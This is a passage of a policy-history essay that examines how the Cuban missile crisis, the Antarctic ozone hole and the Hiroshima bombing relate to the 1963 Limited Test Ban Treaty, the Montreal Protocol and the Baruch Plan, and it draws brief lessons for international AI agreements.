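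## Did the Cuban missile crisis produce the 1963 test ban?

A near miss might teach governments what a disaster would, without the deaths. The usual example is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war. Just over nine months later, they and Britain signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, call it the first agreement negotiated to regulate the superpowers' nuclear competition. But the three governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958, and the United States and Britain had offered a treaty with the same scope two months before the crisis.

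### Castle Bravo and the first talks

Public pressure for a ban grew after an American hydrogen bomb test, Castle Bravo, went wrong at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific at the end of February 1954. According to *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003), the testers expected 8 megatons and got 15, about a thousand times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Fallout, the radioactive debris from the explosion, reached the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, and contributed to one man's death. An American military study estimated that a bomb of this size could make some 5,000 square miles dangerous to human life.

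Bravo meets Birkland's criteria for a focusing event about as well as the missile crisis does, and it is more directly connected to a treaty on testing. But it did not produce a quick agreement. Between 1953 and 1958 the three nuclear powers exploded 231 weapons in the atmosphere. The US Atomic Energy Commission denied that this harmed anyone's health, although its own studies raised questions about radioactive strontium in food. By April 1958 the Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, was asking colleagues whether better nuclear weapons were worth the "moral isolation of the United States".

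The Soviet Union announced at the end of March 1958 that it would stop testing, which put pressure on the United States and Britain. That summer Eastern and Western scientists met in Geneva and concluded that 170 monitoring posts could detect 90% of underground tests down to five kilotons. All three countries suspended testing in the autumn and began negotiating a permanent ban.

The talks soon stalled over verification. In January 1959 the Americans announced new data suggesting that underground tests were much harder to tell from earthquakes than the scientists in Geneva had thought. The Soviet delegates rightly disputed the figures. US Air Force analysts had greatly overestimated the number of small Soviet earthquakes, but their work was so secret that nobody found the mistake for several years.

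The two sides had nevertheless moved closer by spring 1960. On 1 May, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and the Paris summit that might have settled the remaining questions collapsed. In September 1961, during a confrontation over Berlin, the Soviet Union resumed testing. Its largest bomb that autumn yielded 50 megatons. *MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko, 2018), which draws on Soviet archives, argues that the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, wanted to make up for the prestige he had lost by having to build the Berlin Wall. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, and in 1962 the nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests.

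### The offer of August 1962

On 27 August 1962 the United States and Britain presented two draft treaties in Geneva. The first banned all nuclear tests and required inspections. The second banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. *Joint Statement With Prime Minister Macmillan on Nuclear Testing* (Kennedy and Macmillan, 1962) said that this second treaty needed no inspections on the ground. The two governments preferred the first draft but were willing to sign either. The 1963 treaty covered the same three environments as the second draft.

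The Soviet delegate rejected the complete ban that day and attacked the other proposal as an attempt to legalise underground testing, according to Papers Past's *Russia Rejects Western Test Ban Proposals*. The timing was poor because the Soviet Union had just begun a new series of tests. In the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Twenty-Fourth Meeting* (1962), the American delegate Arthur Dean complained that the press had already reported eight of them.

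It was also at least the third such offer. President Eisenhower had proposed a ban on atmospheric tests in April 1959, and Kennedy and Macmillan had proposed one in September 1961, but Khrushchev turned down both.

### The crisis and the quarrel over inspections

In mid-October 1962 an American U-2 spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites under construction in Cuba. On 22 October Kennedy announced a naval blockade of the island and demanded that the Soviet Union remove the missiles. Five days later a Soviet crew shot down a U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot. That same day another U-2, which was flying near the North Pole to collect debris from Soviet nuclear tests, strayed over Siberia, and Soviet fighters took off to intercept it. Both countries kept testing nuclear weapons during the crisis.

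On 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and, secretly, to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Craig and Radchenko write that Khrushchev had his acceptance broadcast on the radio because he feared that any delay could start a war by accident.

The same day, Khrushchev wrote that he wanted to continue discussing disarmament, and Kennedy replied that they might make real progress "as we step back from danger". The *Editorial Note* on these letters from the US State Department's Office of the Historian shows that Kennedy named a test ban as one of his priorities.

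Khrushchev took this up on 19 December. With the Cuban crisis over, he wrote, they could solve the "far simpler" question of nuclear tests, and he offered two or three inspections a year on Soviet territory. Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, welcomed the offer but said the United States wanted eight to ten. Khrushchev believed that Dean had told a Soviet deputy minister, Vasily Kuznetsov, that two to four would be enough. Dean insisted he had mentioned only eight to ten. According to Rusk, in *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor*, a Soviet official complained to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who carried messages between the two sides, that Soviet leaders felt "hoodwinked".

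Khrushchev's offer was less of a breakthrough than it looked, because the Soviet Union had offered inspections before. A chronology in Time magazine lists a Soviet offer of three inspections in August 1960, which Moscow withdrew in November 1961.

| Date | Yearly inspections Moscow would accept | Yearly inspections Washington wanted |
|---|---|---|
| August 1960 | 3 | 20 |
| November 1961 | 0 | 12 to 20 |
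| December 1962 | 2 or 3 | 8 to 10 |
| April 1963 | 3 | 7 |
| July 1963 | 0 | None for a ban that exempted underground tests |

The number of inspections mattered because inspectors could visit only a sample of the tremors that instruments could not identify. Burr and Montford explain that the original figure of 20 was meant to cover a fifth of them, which implies about 100 a year. If 10 of those 100 were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random, they would have a 90% chance of visiting at least one test site with 20 inspections, 53% with seven, and 27% with three. Real inspectors would have done better by using intelligence reports to choose sites. If there were fewer unexplained tremors than the Americans assumed, a smaller quota would have given the same chance of catching a test.

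Khrushchev, by contrast, worried about inspections because, as he later wrote, inspectors would have discovered how weak the Soviet Union was. He considered even three visits a large concession, while many American senators and generals thought seven were too few.

By mid-April 1963, nearly six months after the crisis, the negotiations were stuck again, and fear of nuclear war had not led the two sides to resolve a difference of four inspections a year. In a joint letter of 15 April, included in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), Kennedy and Macmillan told Khrushchev that they had "reached an impasse". The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on an earlier letter from Macmillan includes his remark that Khrushchev had reportedly lost interest in a test ban.

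### The hotline and the Moscow talks

Kennedy and Macmillan offered to send senior envoys to Moscow, and Khrushchev agreed. Kennedy announced the talks on 10 June 1963 in a speech at American University. He called for better relations with the Soviet Union and promised not to test in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. Khrushchev later called the speech the best by any president since Roosevelt.

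Ten days after the speech, American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva agreed to set up the hotline, a direct teleprinter link between Washington and Moscow. During the crisis, messages between the two leaders had taken hours to transmit, translate and deliver. Of the crisis's results, the hotline most clearly reflects what went wrong in October 1962, although the United States had already proposed better emergency communications that April. The hotline was also cheap and didn't require either country to give up a weapon.

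American officials still expected little from the Moscow talks. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, August 21* describes a meeting on 13 June at which Averell Harriman, who was to lead the American team, was not optimistic, and some others doubted that a partial ban was worth much. Their expectations changed on 2 July, when Khrushchev said in East Berlin that he would accept a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

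When the talks opened on 15 July, Khrushchev withdrew his offer of two or three inspections. Harriman and the British envoy, Lord Hailsham, did not argue. They said for the record that they preferred a complete ban, then started work on the limited one. The negotiators initialled a text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August. The US Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, and it took effect on 10 October.

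### What the exemption for underground tests cost

An explosion in the atmosphere releases radioactive debris that aircraft can collect outside the country that set it off. Other countries can also detect explosions in space and under water from a distance. A small underground test may leave little more than a tremor that looks like an earthquake. Once the negotiators exempted underground tests, each side could check the other with its own equipment, and the two sides no longer had to agree on the number of inspections.

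The arms race continued underground after the treaty. Kimball and Boese write that Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising them an aggressive programme of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Partial Test Ban Treaty*, a complete ban at that time could have prevented the development of warheads small enough to fit several on one missile.

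France and China refused to sign the treaty. France conducted 50 atmospheric tests in the South Pacific from the mid-1960s to the mid-1970s, and China conducted 23 between 1964 and 1980. Kennedy had hoped that a test ban would discourage China from building a bomb, but China tested its first one 14 months after the signing.

The treaty was a success for public health, because the three countries that signed it never tested in the atmosphere again. But ending those tests also removed the part of the arms race that people could see and feared. Kimball and Boese think public pressure for a complete ban weakened as a result. Governments did not agree on one until 1996, and it has still not entered into force.

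### Why Khrushchev changed his mind

The United States and Britain had been willing to sign a limited ban for years, so the main question is why Khrushchev accepted in July 1963 what he had rejected in August 1962. The crisis is the obvious explanation. In *Kennedy, Khrushchev, and the test ban*, Glenn Seaborg, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission during the crisis, traces the trust between the two leaders to its peaceful end. Their letters support his account. In a December 1962 letter, Khrushchev connected the end of the crisis with a test ban and restored his old offer of inspections.

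But Khrushchev had withdrawn that offer by the time the Moscow talks began. He made the concession that led to the treaty more than eight months after the crisis, in a speech in East Berlin.

Khrushchev had also been afraid of nuclear war long before Cuba. Craig and Radchenko write that in 1954 he read a warning from Soviet atomic scientists that such a war would annihilate the countries that fought it. He later said he could not sleep for several days after learning what the weapons could do. In February 1960 he told colleagues that the Soviet Union should offer to destroy its missiles. The next year he resumed testing anyway. The crisis may have made his fear more urgent, but he had already been afraid for eight years without accepting a limited ban.

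Public alarm over fallout is another possible cause. Robert Williams and Paul Viotti, whom the Nuclear Museum quotes, call the treaty a direct response to concern about environmental damage from testing. Fallout explains why a ban that exempted underground tests was worth having, and alarm about it helped Kennedy in the Senate. It explains the timing less well, because people were already alarmed in August 1962, when the Soviet delegate rejected the limited ban. Still, the record number of tests that year probably added to the pressure.

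Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty because of his quarrel with China. The Soviet Union and China were competing to lead the world's communist parties, and in July 1963 a Chinese delegation was in Moscow for bitter talks that began three days after the East Berlin speech. On 18 July Harriman cabled that Khrushchev's "first preoccupation" was this quarrel. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the Moscow test ban talks summarises his theory that Khrushchev would get as many countries as possible to join the treaty and so isolate China as the one that refused. Western diplomats gave Time the same explanation that summer.

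This explanation fits the timing better than the crisis does, but Harriman was guessing at another government's motives after three days of talks. Khrushchev ignored American hints about joint action against the Chinese nuclear programme and told Harriman that China would be more restrained once it had the bomb. Khrushchev may have wanted to embarrass China more than to disarm it. He was also worried about West Germany getting nuclear weapons, and a test ban would make that harder.

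The crisis also affected the quarrel with China. The National Interest's *The Strange Story of Russia and China’s 1960s Nuclear Weapons Break-Up* quotes a CIA report from the last week of October 1962, which described Chinese complaints that Moscow had been "weak-kneed" over Cuba. The retreat gave China a new argument against Khrushchev, and it gave him more reason to show that his policy of dealing with the West could produce results. The official who complained to Cousins had warned that Soviet policy would change if Khrushchev didn't get them.

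The state of the test programmes probably mattered too. In August 1962 a limited ban would have forced the Soviet Union to abandon a series of tests it had just started. That series was over by the end of December. The timing cannot be the whole explanation, because American officials still expected another Soviet series in June 1963.

### How much the crisis explains

The crisis played a real but limited part in the treaty, judging by the four tests of causation. The timing is mixed evidence. Khrushchev made an offer within two months, but the negotiations were deadlocked by April, and the decisive change came in July. The letters are somewhat stronger evidence. Kennedy linked the end of the crisis to a test ban on the day it ended, and Khrushchev did so in December. But these letters soon became public, and leaders who expect publication may overstate their goodwill. The letters suggest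 that the crisis made both men want an agreement, but not that it made Khrushchev willing to accept this one.

Without the crisis, there would still have been a Western draft treaty, years of technical work, a worldwide campaign against fallout and a growing split between Moscow and Beijing. ADST (2016), a collection of interviews with American diplomats, links the speed of the Moscow talks to nearly a decade of earlier deliberations. A limited ban would probably have come anyway, perhaps a year or two later. That delay could have been serious, because Kennedy died in November 1963 and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964. Their successors, who agreed in 1967 to keep nuclear weapons out of space, might also have agreed to a limited test ban.

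Two earlier crises set back the same negotiations. The U-2 incident ended the best chance of an agreement in 1960, and the confrontation over Berlin accompanied the end of the testing moratorium in 1961. Only the Cuban crisis was followed by progress. It was by far the most frightening of the three, which may be why, but three cases are too few to show that fear leads to arms control.

The humiliation of the Cuban crisis gave Khrushchev a reason to negotiate, but it also gave his generals a reason to ask for more missiles. Kuznetsov reportedly told an American official soon afterwards that the United States would never be able to do this to the Soviets again. By the end of the decade the Soviet Union had roughly as many intercontinental missiles as the United States. It had planned part of this expansion before the crisis, so the crisis was only one reason for it.

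### A near miss that both leaders lived through

The Cuban crisis never became a catastrophe, which is the most important fact about it for the claim that a missing catastrophe explains the lack of a binding AI agreement. Few people died, and neither government had to answer public demands for revenge. Each leader could present the outcome at home as a success for restraint. If the crisis did help bring about the test ban, then a crisis can help produce a treaty even if it stops short of disaster.

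The crisis was also unusually personal. Cousins recalled Khrushchev saying that he had asked his military advisers whether they could promise that standing firm would not kill 500 million people. He said they looked at him as if he were mad or a traitor. Kennedy wrote in December 1962 that perhaps only those responsible for controlling nuclear weapons fully understood what using them would mean. Both men had spent a week making decisions that could have started a war, and each had seen the other back away from one. They knew what had happened and who was responsible without needing an inquiry.

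An AI near miss would probably reach heads of government differently than the missile crisis did. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, the system belonged to a company, and engineers were the first to respond. A president who reads a briefing about such an event has less reason to be frightened than Kennedy had, and no particular reason to think his rival is frightened too.

The first results of the Cuban crisis also involved few countries. The hotline linked two, as would the US–China channel for AI incidents discussed in 2026. Three countries negotiated the test ban and only afterwards invited the rest of the world to join. They could leave out France and China because the two superpowers carried out most of the tests. The United States and China could also start alone on AI, but they would need a rule that each could check from outside the other's territory. For nuclear tests, a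 draft treaty already contained such a rule in 1962.

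## Did the Antarctic ozone hole produce the Montreal Protocol?

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is another agreement that people often credit to an alarming event that killed nobody. In May 1985, British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring. Twenty-eight months later, governments agreed to halve their use of the chemicals they suspected of causing the loss. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, a short history from an environmental think tank, describes the protocol as "spurred on" by the hole. The chief American negotiator, Richard Benedick, denied that it was a response to any harmful event. Scientists established the cause of the hole only after governments had signed.

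| Date | Event | What scientists knew |
|---|---|---|
| June 1974 | Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland publish their hypothesis | Theory only |
| 1978 | US ban on most sprays containing CFCs takes effect | Theory only |
| March 1985 | Vienna Convention | Theory only |
| May 1985 | British paper on the Antarctic hole | Large seasonal loss, cause unknown |
| September 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Cause of the hole still in dispute |
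| Autumn 1987 to March 1988 | Results of an Antarctic expedition and a scientific review | CFCs caused the hole; smaller losses further north |
| June 1990 | London revisions | Stronger evidence of the same |

### Eleven years of theory

Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs ultraviolet light that can cause skin cancer and damage crops. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap chemicals that manufacturers used in spray cans, refrigerators and insulating foam, and to clean electronics. They were not flammable or poisonous, and they hardly reacted with anything. Molina and Rowland, two chemists in California, argued that CFCs therefore lasted long enough to drift into the upper atmosphere, where ultraviolet light would break them apart and release chlorine. Chlorine destroys ozone without being used up, so a single atom can destroy a great many ozone molecules.

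Americans acted on the theory before anyone had measured a loss of ozone. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other companies followed, and federal agencies then banned most of the remaining CFC sprays. European governments rejected this approach. In March 1977, the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) brought together experts from 32 countries to draw up a plan for joint research, according to Earth Magazine's *Benchmarks*.

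Concern faded in the early 1980s. America's National Academy of Sciences had predicted that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer, but by 1983 it had cut its estimate to 2–4%. UNEP had meanwhile begun talks on a convention, in which each side proposed a rule that would cost it little. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to ban CFC sprays, as most of them had already done. The European Community, whose factories had plenty of unused capacity, preferred a limit on production capacity.

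The Vienna Convention of March 1985 avoided this quarrel by requiring cooperation on research and monitoring but no cuts. The conference also asked UNEP to continue work on a CFC protocol and, if possible, to hold a conference in 1987 to adopt it. Governments had therefore set the 1987 target for Montreal two months before the paper on the ozone hole appeared.

### A hole that nobody had predicted

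The British team had measured ozone from Halley Bay in Antarctica for decades, and early spring levels there had fallen by about 40% since the 1960s. A Japanese scientist had reported very low values from another Antarctic station in 1984, but *Defining the Threat to the Ozone Layer*, by the US atmospheric agency NOAA, says that other scientists recognised their full significance only after the British paper.

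The models had predicted slow thinning of the ozone layer around the world, not a sudden local collapse. *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (Benedick, 2005) explains that chlorine over Antarctica had risen from a natural 0.6 parts per billion to about 2 with no visible effect, and that ozone then fell sharply. Scientists did not know this in 1985. Some suspected CFCs, while others thought the cause could be winds or changes in the sun.

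The hole fits Birkland's definition of a focusing event only loosely. It revealed a possible danger, but it had been growing since about 1979, and the public heard of it well after the experts. The *New York Times* reported it on an inside page in November 1985, six months after the scientific paper. NASA's coloured satellite images reached a much larger audience in 1986, when television stations began to show them. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, argues that the word "hole" added urgency, because people had imagined the ozone layer as a fabric slowly wearing thin.

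### What governments agreed in Montreal

On 16 September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the protocol, which covered five CFCs and three halons (used mainly in fire extinguishers). Industrialised countries had to freeze their use of the CFCs at the 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut it by 20% from mid-1993 and by 50% from mid-1998. They had to freeze their use of halons from 1992. Developing countries that used little of either could delay these steps by ten years. Time magazine put the expected worldwide cut in CFC production at only 35% by 1999.

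The trade rules made it costly to stay out. Members had to stop importing the chemicals from non-members within a year of the treaty taking effect, and to prepare similar restrictions on products containing them, such as refrigerators. This dealt with the fear of acting alone, because a country that hoped to profit from its neighbours' restraint would lose more customers each time another neighbour joined.

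Members also had to review the rules in 1990 and at least every four years after that, with advice from panels of experts. They could tighten the cuts by a two-thirds majority if that majority accounted for at least half of the members' total consumption. The new cuts would bind every member, including those that voted against them. The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, by contrast, work by consensus.

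The protocol's cuts were modest compared with what some officials thought necessary. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) claimed in 1986 that only an immediate 85% cut would stop chlorine from building up. If so, natural processes removed about 15 units for every 100 that people released. With the protocol's 50% cut, people would still have released 50 units, so chlorine would have risen by 35 units a year instead of 85, or about 60% more slowly. Negotiators who wanted mainly to close the hole would have needed a much larger cut, though they might have been unable to get it.

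### Benedick and Litfin

Benedick told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as "an anomaly", because it did not fit the models and might have had natural causes. He called the protocol preventive and "not a response to harmful developments or events". He gave more credit to an international assessment that about 150 scientists had begun in 1984, before the hole became known.

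The scientific case for cutting CFC emissions did not depend on the ozone hole. Models predicted that steady emissions would destroy little ozone for decades, but CFC use was growing again, and the industry expected it to keep growing by several per cent a year. At 3% a year, emissions would triple in about 37 years and quintuple in about 54. By 1986 even the chemical company DuPont accepted that emissions at three to five times the level at the time would cause significant ozone loss.

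Benedick also had a tactical reason to keep quiet about the hole. He insisted that his delegation never exaggerate the science, because he did not want to give opponents something to use against it. If he had based his case on the hole and scientists had then found that wind caused it, the Europeans could have dismissed the rest of his argument too.

In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin questioned how far science had driven the agreement. Parson (1997), in *International Environmental Negotiations*, quotes her remark that it is "almost tautological" that negotiators who agree on facts are more likely to agree on policy. She was interested in how they came to prefer one reading of the facts. The same models supported cuts if a delegate assumed that emissions would grow, but inaction if he assumed that they would stay steady. According to Parson, Litfin argues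 that the hole was crucial in making some readings more acceptable than others, even though negotiators claimed not to be considering it.

Grevsmühl and Briday (2023), in *Satellite images as tools of visual diplomacy*, agree with her. They argue that NASA's pictures "loomed large" for many of those involved, including experts, diplomats and television viewers.

Both accounts could be true, since Benedick describes the arguments that delegates used and Litfin asks why some of those arguments succeeded. But Benedick was defending his own achievement, which would be greater if the treaty was based on foresight rather than fear. According to Parson, Litfin acknowledged that her approach could not test rival explanations.

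Comparing countries provides a little evidence about the hole's effect. Every government learned about the hole, so it cannot explain why the United States pushed for controls and Europe resisted. Britain, whose scientists had discovered it, remained opposed to strict controls and in 1985 stopped funding the team's work. Benedick says the US chemical industry's trade association replaced the money because it wanted an answer either way. American newspapers covered ozone more than European ones did, but this was already true in the mid-1970s, before the hole was discovered.

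The ozone hole may explain why the United States began asking for much more. Early in 1985, the Americans wanted a ban on CFC sprays. By November 1986, they were suggesting a 95% cut in all CFC production, according to a newspaper column from the time by the environmental scientist Donella Meadows. But the new assessment and the return of rapid growth in CFC use also came between those dates, so the change cannot be attributed to the hole alone.

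### What DuPont had ready

DuPont, an American company with nearly a quarter of the world's capacity to make CFCs in the mid-1970s, promised in 1975 to stop making them if credible research showed a serious threat. It spent the next decade arguing that research had not shown one. By 1980 it had identified several possible substitutes. It then stopped funding work on them, because customers would not pay more while ordinary CFCs were legal and the new Reagan administration seemed unlikely to ban them.

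In June 1986, two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, began to calculate how continued growth in production would affect ozone. They found significant losses in almost every scenario, and senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level. In September, an industry group that DuPont had helped to found announced that it would accept international controls. The Foreign Service Journal (2010) partly credits a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, where Benedick helped to win over sceptical companies.

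DuPont announced its own change of position the same month, supporting a UN protocol to limit worldwide emissions. Its reasons were the renewed growth in CFC use, the lack of any known safe growth rate, and the greenhouse effect. DuPont did not mention the hole in its statement, and it cited measurements showing no lasting change in global ozone over 20 years.

The hole may still have had an influence, despite this omission. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a "political trigger" that broke a policy stalemate. They report that Steed and the director of the industry group expected strict American rules unless the industry acted first. The hole had helped create that expectation, whatever DuPont said in public.

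When the Montreal Protocol was signed, DuPont had promising alternatives to CFCs but few finished products. The company said in 1986 that alternatives would need roughly five years of toxicity tests, factory construction and changes to equipment. In March 1988, six months after the signing, its leading candidate for refrigerators still needed at least five years of safety tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*. Some later accounts overstate how prepared the company was. The article that proposed the five conditions, in the AI policy newsletter The Option Space, says that DuPont had already developed profitable alternatives.

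It did have good reason to expect a profit. CFC prices had not risen in real terms for more than a decade. Analysts expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and few companies had the skill to make them. Only government limits could create a market for such expensive chemicals, and only an international agreement would impose those limits on European competitors too. The extra cost would matter little to buyers, because the chemical made up a small part of a refrigerator's price.

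The profit motive explains DuPont's support for a treaty better than it explains the 50% cut. In 1986 the company supported a limit but not a reduction. *Du Pont*, a hostile case study, quotes the company's 1987 testimony to Congress that "there is no immediate crisis that demands unilateral regulation". Grevsmühl and Briday write that even the largest American producers opposed a binding treaty until the last months before Montreal. That is hard to reconcile with DuPont's 1986 statement, unless the companies accepted a treaty in principle and disputed how much it would require.

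### American law and UNEP's mediator

The companies' fear of domestic regulation had a legal basis that predated the ozone hole. The Clean Air Act of 1977 allowed the EPA to restrict any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to harm the ozone layer and thereby endanger people, without proving that harm was occurring. In 1984 an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, sued the EPA for failing to follow up its 1980 plan to regulate more uses of CFCs. The settlement gave the agency a 1987 deadline to propose new rules or explain why none were needed.

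American producers also resented having lost an estimated 20% of the world market because of the ban on sprays, while European companies went on selling CFCs for the same purpose. If stricter rules were coming, the American producers wanted their competitors to face them too. Grundmann considers this demand for equal treatment important in the talks and thinks it may explain why American companies changed their position in 1986 and European ones did not.

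The American position nearly collapsed in spring 1987, when officials who disliked regulation tried to weaken it and replace Benedick. They suggested that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Newspapers and members of Congress ridiculed the idea, industry stayed out of the fight, and President Reagan confirmed that he wanted strong controls. Public interest in the hole probably made the ridicule more damaging, though the proposal would have been easy to mock anyway.

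Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist at UNEP, became the main mediator almost by accident. Parson recounts how Patrick Szell, a British government lawyer who took part in the talks, described it. Tolba took over a meeting when the chairman had to leave suddenly while two factions were deadlocked, and he kept the role for several years. Szell also observed that supporters of strong controls repeatedly used periods of high public concern to speed up the talks. When the concern faded, governments did not reverse the measures they had already accepted.

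Szell's account of the hole's role is believable. UNEP, the American lawsuit, the companies' rivalry and the 1987 target date would probably have produced a protocol within a few years, perhaps a freeze or a small cut. The hole gave people who wanted a stronger one a good moment to demand it. But no delegate is known to have written privately that the hole changed his position.

### The stronger deal of 1990

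The evidence is much better for the years after Montreal. An American-led expedition was flying instruments through the hole while diplomats were still negotiating. About two weeks after the signing, it reported high levels of reactive chlorine and the largest seasonal ozone loss yet. In March 1988, the international Ozone Trends Panel found that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere, by 1.7% to 3% on average and by up to 6% in winter.

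Benedick and Grundmann disagree about what the panel proved. Benedick said in 2001 that scientists had found the "smoking gun" linking CFCs to the hole, while Grundmann writes that the panel agreed on the decline in global ozone but not on its causes. They are partly discussing different findings. The panel was confident that man-made chlorine was the main cause of the Antarctic hole, but more cautious about what caused the smaller losses elsewhere.

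On 4 March 1988 DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, wrote to three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFCs. Less than two weeks later the panel, with McFarland as its only member from industry, published its findings. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs. Maxwell and Briscoe think the company had made its choice in 1986 and was only speeding up. They are probably right that it already expected to move to substitutes, but Heckert's letter suggests that the panel's findings determined when the company gave up CFCs entirely.

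The link to CFCs also changed what a sensible treaty would require. Chlorine had reached about 3 parts per billion, and scientists now thought the hole could not close until chlorine fell to about 2. Holding chlorine steady would make the hole permanent, and a 50% cut in CFC production would still let chlorine rise. Governments that wanted the hole to close therefore needed to end production almost completely.

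Britain, which had resisted controls before Montreal, hosted a conference in March 1989 to win support for stronger ones. In London in June 1990, the protocol's members agreed to phase out the main CFCs by 2000. They also added other chemicals to the list and created a fund to help poorer countries, whose growing use of these chemicals could have undone the cuts. The new chemicals and the fund required ratification by national parliaments, but the faster timetable for the original CFCs did not, because the protocol already allowed members to tighten existing limits by vote.

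The hole explains the phase-out agreed in London in 1990 better than the 50% cut of 1987, because by 1990 governments knew what had caused it and what closing it would take. Ozone losses over Europe and North America also contributed to the London agreement by bringing the danger closer to voters, as did DuPont's announcement, which made a complete phase-out look practical.

Governments accepted a first set of limits before scientists had clearly attributed the ozone hole to CFCs, and much more expensive limits afterwards. This counts against the view that states must wait for proof of harm, but it is only modest evidence about how rival military powers would behave. Five companies in four Western countries dominated CFC production, the hardest bargaining was between allies over commercial advantage, and no army had to give up a weapon.

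## Why Hiroshima led to a plan but not to a treaty

The atomic bombing of Japan is the hardest case for the missing-catastrophe view. On 6 August 1945 the United States destroyed much of Hiroshima with a single bomb, and three days later it dropped another on Nagasaki. Within a year it offered to put its atomic industry under an international body and, eventually, to give up its bombs. The Soviet Union refused and tested its own bomb in 1949. By 1959 the world had more than 10,000 nuclear weapons.

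### The bombings as a focusing event

*How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (Wellerstein, 2020) reports that published estimates of the death toll differ by a factor of about two. The low estimates, from the 1940s, are about 70,000 deaths in Hiroshima and 40,000 in Nagasaki. The high ones, from later research, are about 140,000 and 70,000. Even the low total is far above Herger's threshold. Attribution was also clear, since President Truman announced the first bombing himself within a day.

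The bombings were sudden, unprecedented and concentrated in two cities, so they meet most of Birkland's criteria, but not all, because some officials had known about the bomb for years and had already thought about controlling it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes how the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt and Churchill in 1944 to tell the Soviet Union about the project and start talks. That September, two of Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, warned that other countries could catch up within four years and suggested international inspections.

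These ideas made no progress until the public learned what the bomb could do. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, that shock at the end of a terrible war made governments take seriously proposals that would normally have seemed naive. No other weapon of the 1940s attracted plans as radical as those for the atomic bomb.

Two things weakened the shock of Hiroshima. *The Manhattan Project first created the Bomb. Then they created its story* (Drollette, 2026) reports that American officials won over reporters and played down what the bombs had done to people. John Hersey's famous magazine article about six survivors came out only at the end of August 1946, when the negotiations were already going badly. The disaster had also happened to an enemy. Japan was under occupation and did not belong to the United Nations, so no country that had suffered an atomic attack took part in the talks.

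### From the first UN resolution to the Baruch Plan

In November 1945 the United States, Britain and Canada proposed a UN commission on atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December, on condition that the commission answer on security matters to the Security Council, where the Soviets had a veto. On 24 January 1946, less than six months after Hiroshima, the UN General Assembly set up the commission in its first resolution, and no country voted against it. The commission's tasks included proposing how to eliminate atomic weapons and how to protect countries that complied from those that cheated.

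The American government had no detailed plan yet. Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, led a committee to prepare one, and the committee gave the technical work to five consultants. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the group. Its leading thinker was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. The consultants finished *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, in about two months.

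The consultants did not think inspections alone could work. Most of the steps that produce fuel for a power station also produce material for a bomb, so inspectors would have had to guess what each government intended. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could help to make a bomb. Countries could still operate safer facilities under licence. Any unauthorised uranium mine would then break the rules, so inspectors would not have to prove that its owner planned to build weapons.

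The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries. If one government seized the plants on its territory, its rivals would have plants too. The consultants estimated that the government would then need about a year to make enough bombs to be a serious threat, which would give others time to respond. Part of the plan assumed that the Authority could "denature" nuclear fuel so that nobody could use it in weapons, which turned out to be impossible.

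Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American position. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" and made several changes. He left more of the mining and refining to private companies. He also added punishments for violations and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto them. According to *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, the Acheson and Lilienthal groups unanimously opposed the punishments as unworkable.

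Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946 and told the commission it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams, 2005). He argued that a country could build bombs faster than the Security Council could debate the matter. But his own government had insisted on a veto during the UN Charter negotiations because it did not want other countries sending American troops to war.

### Gromyko's answer and the vote

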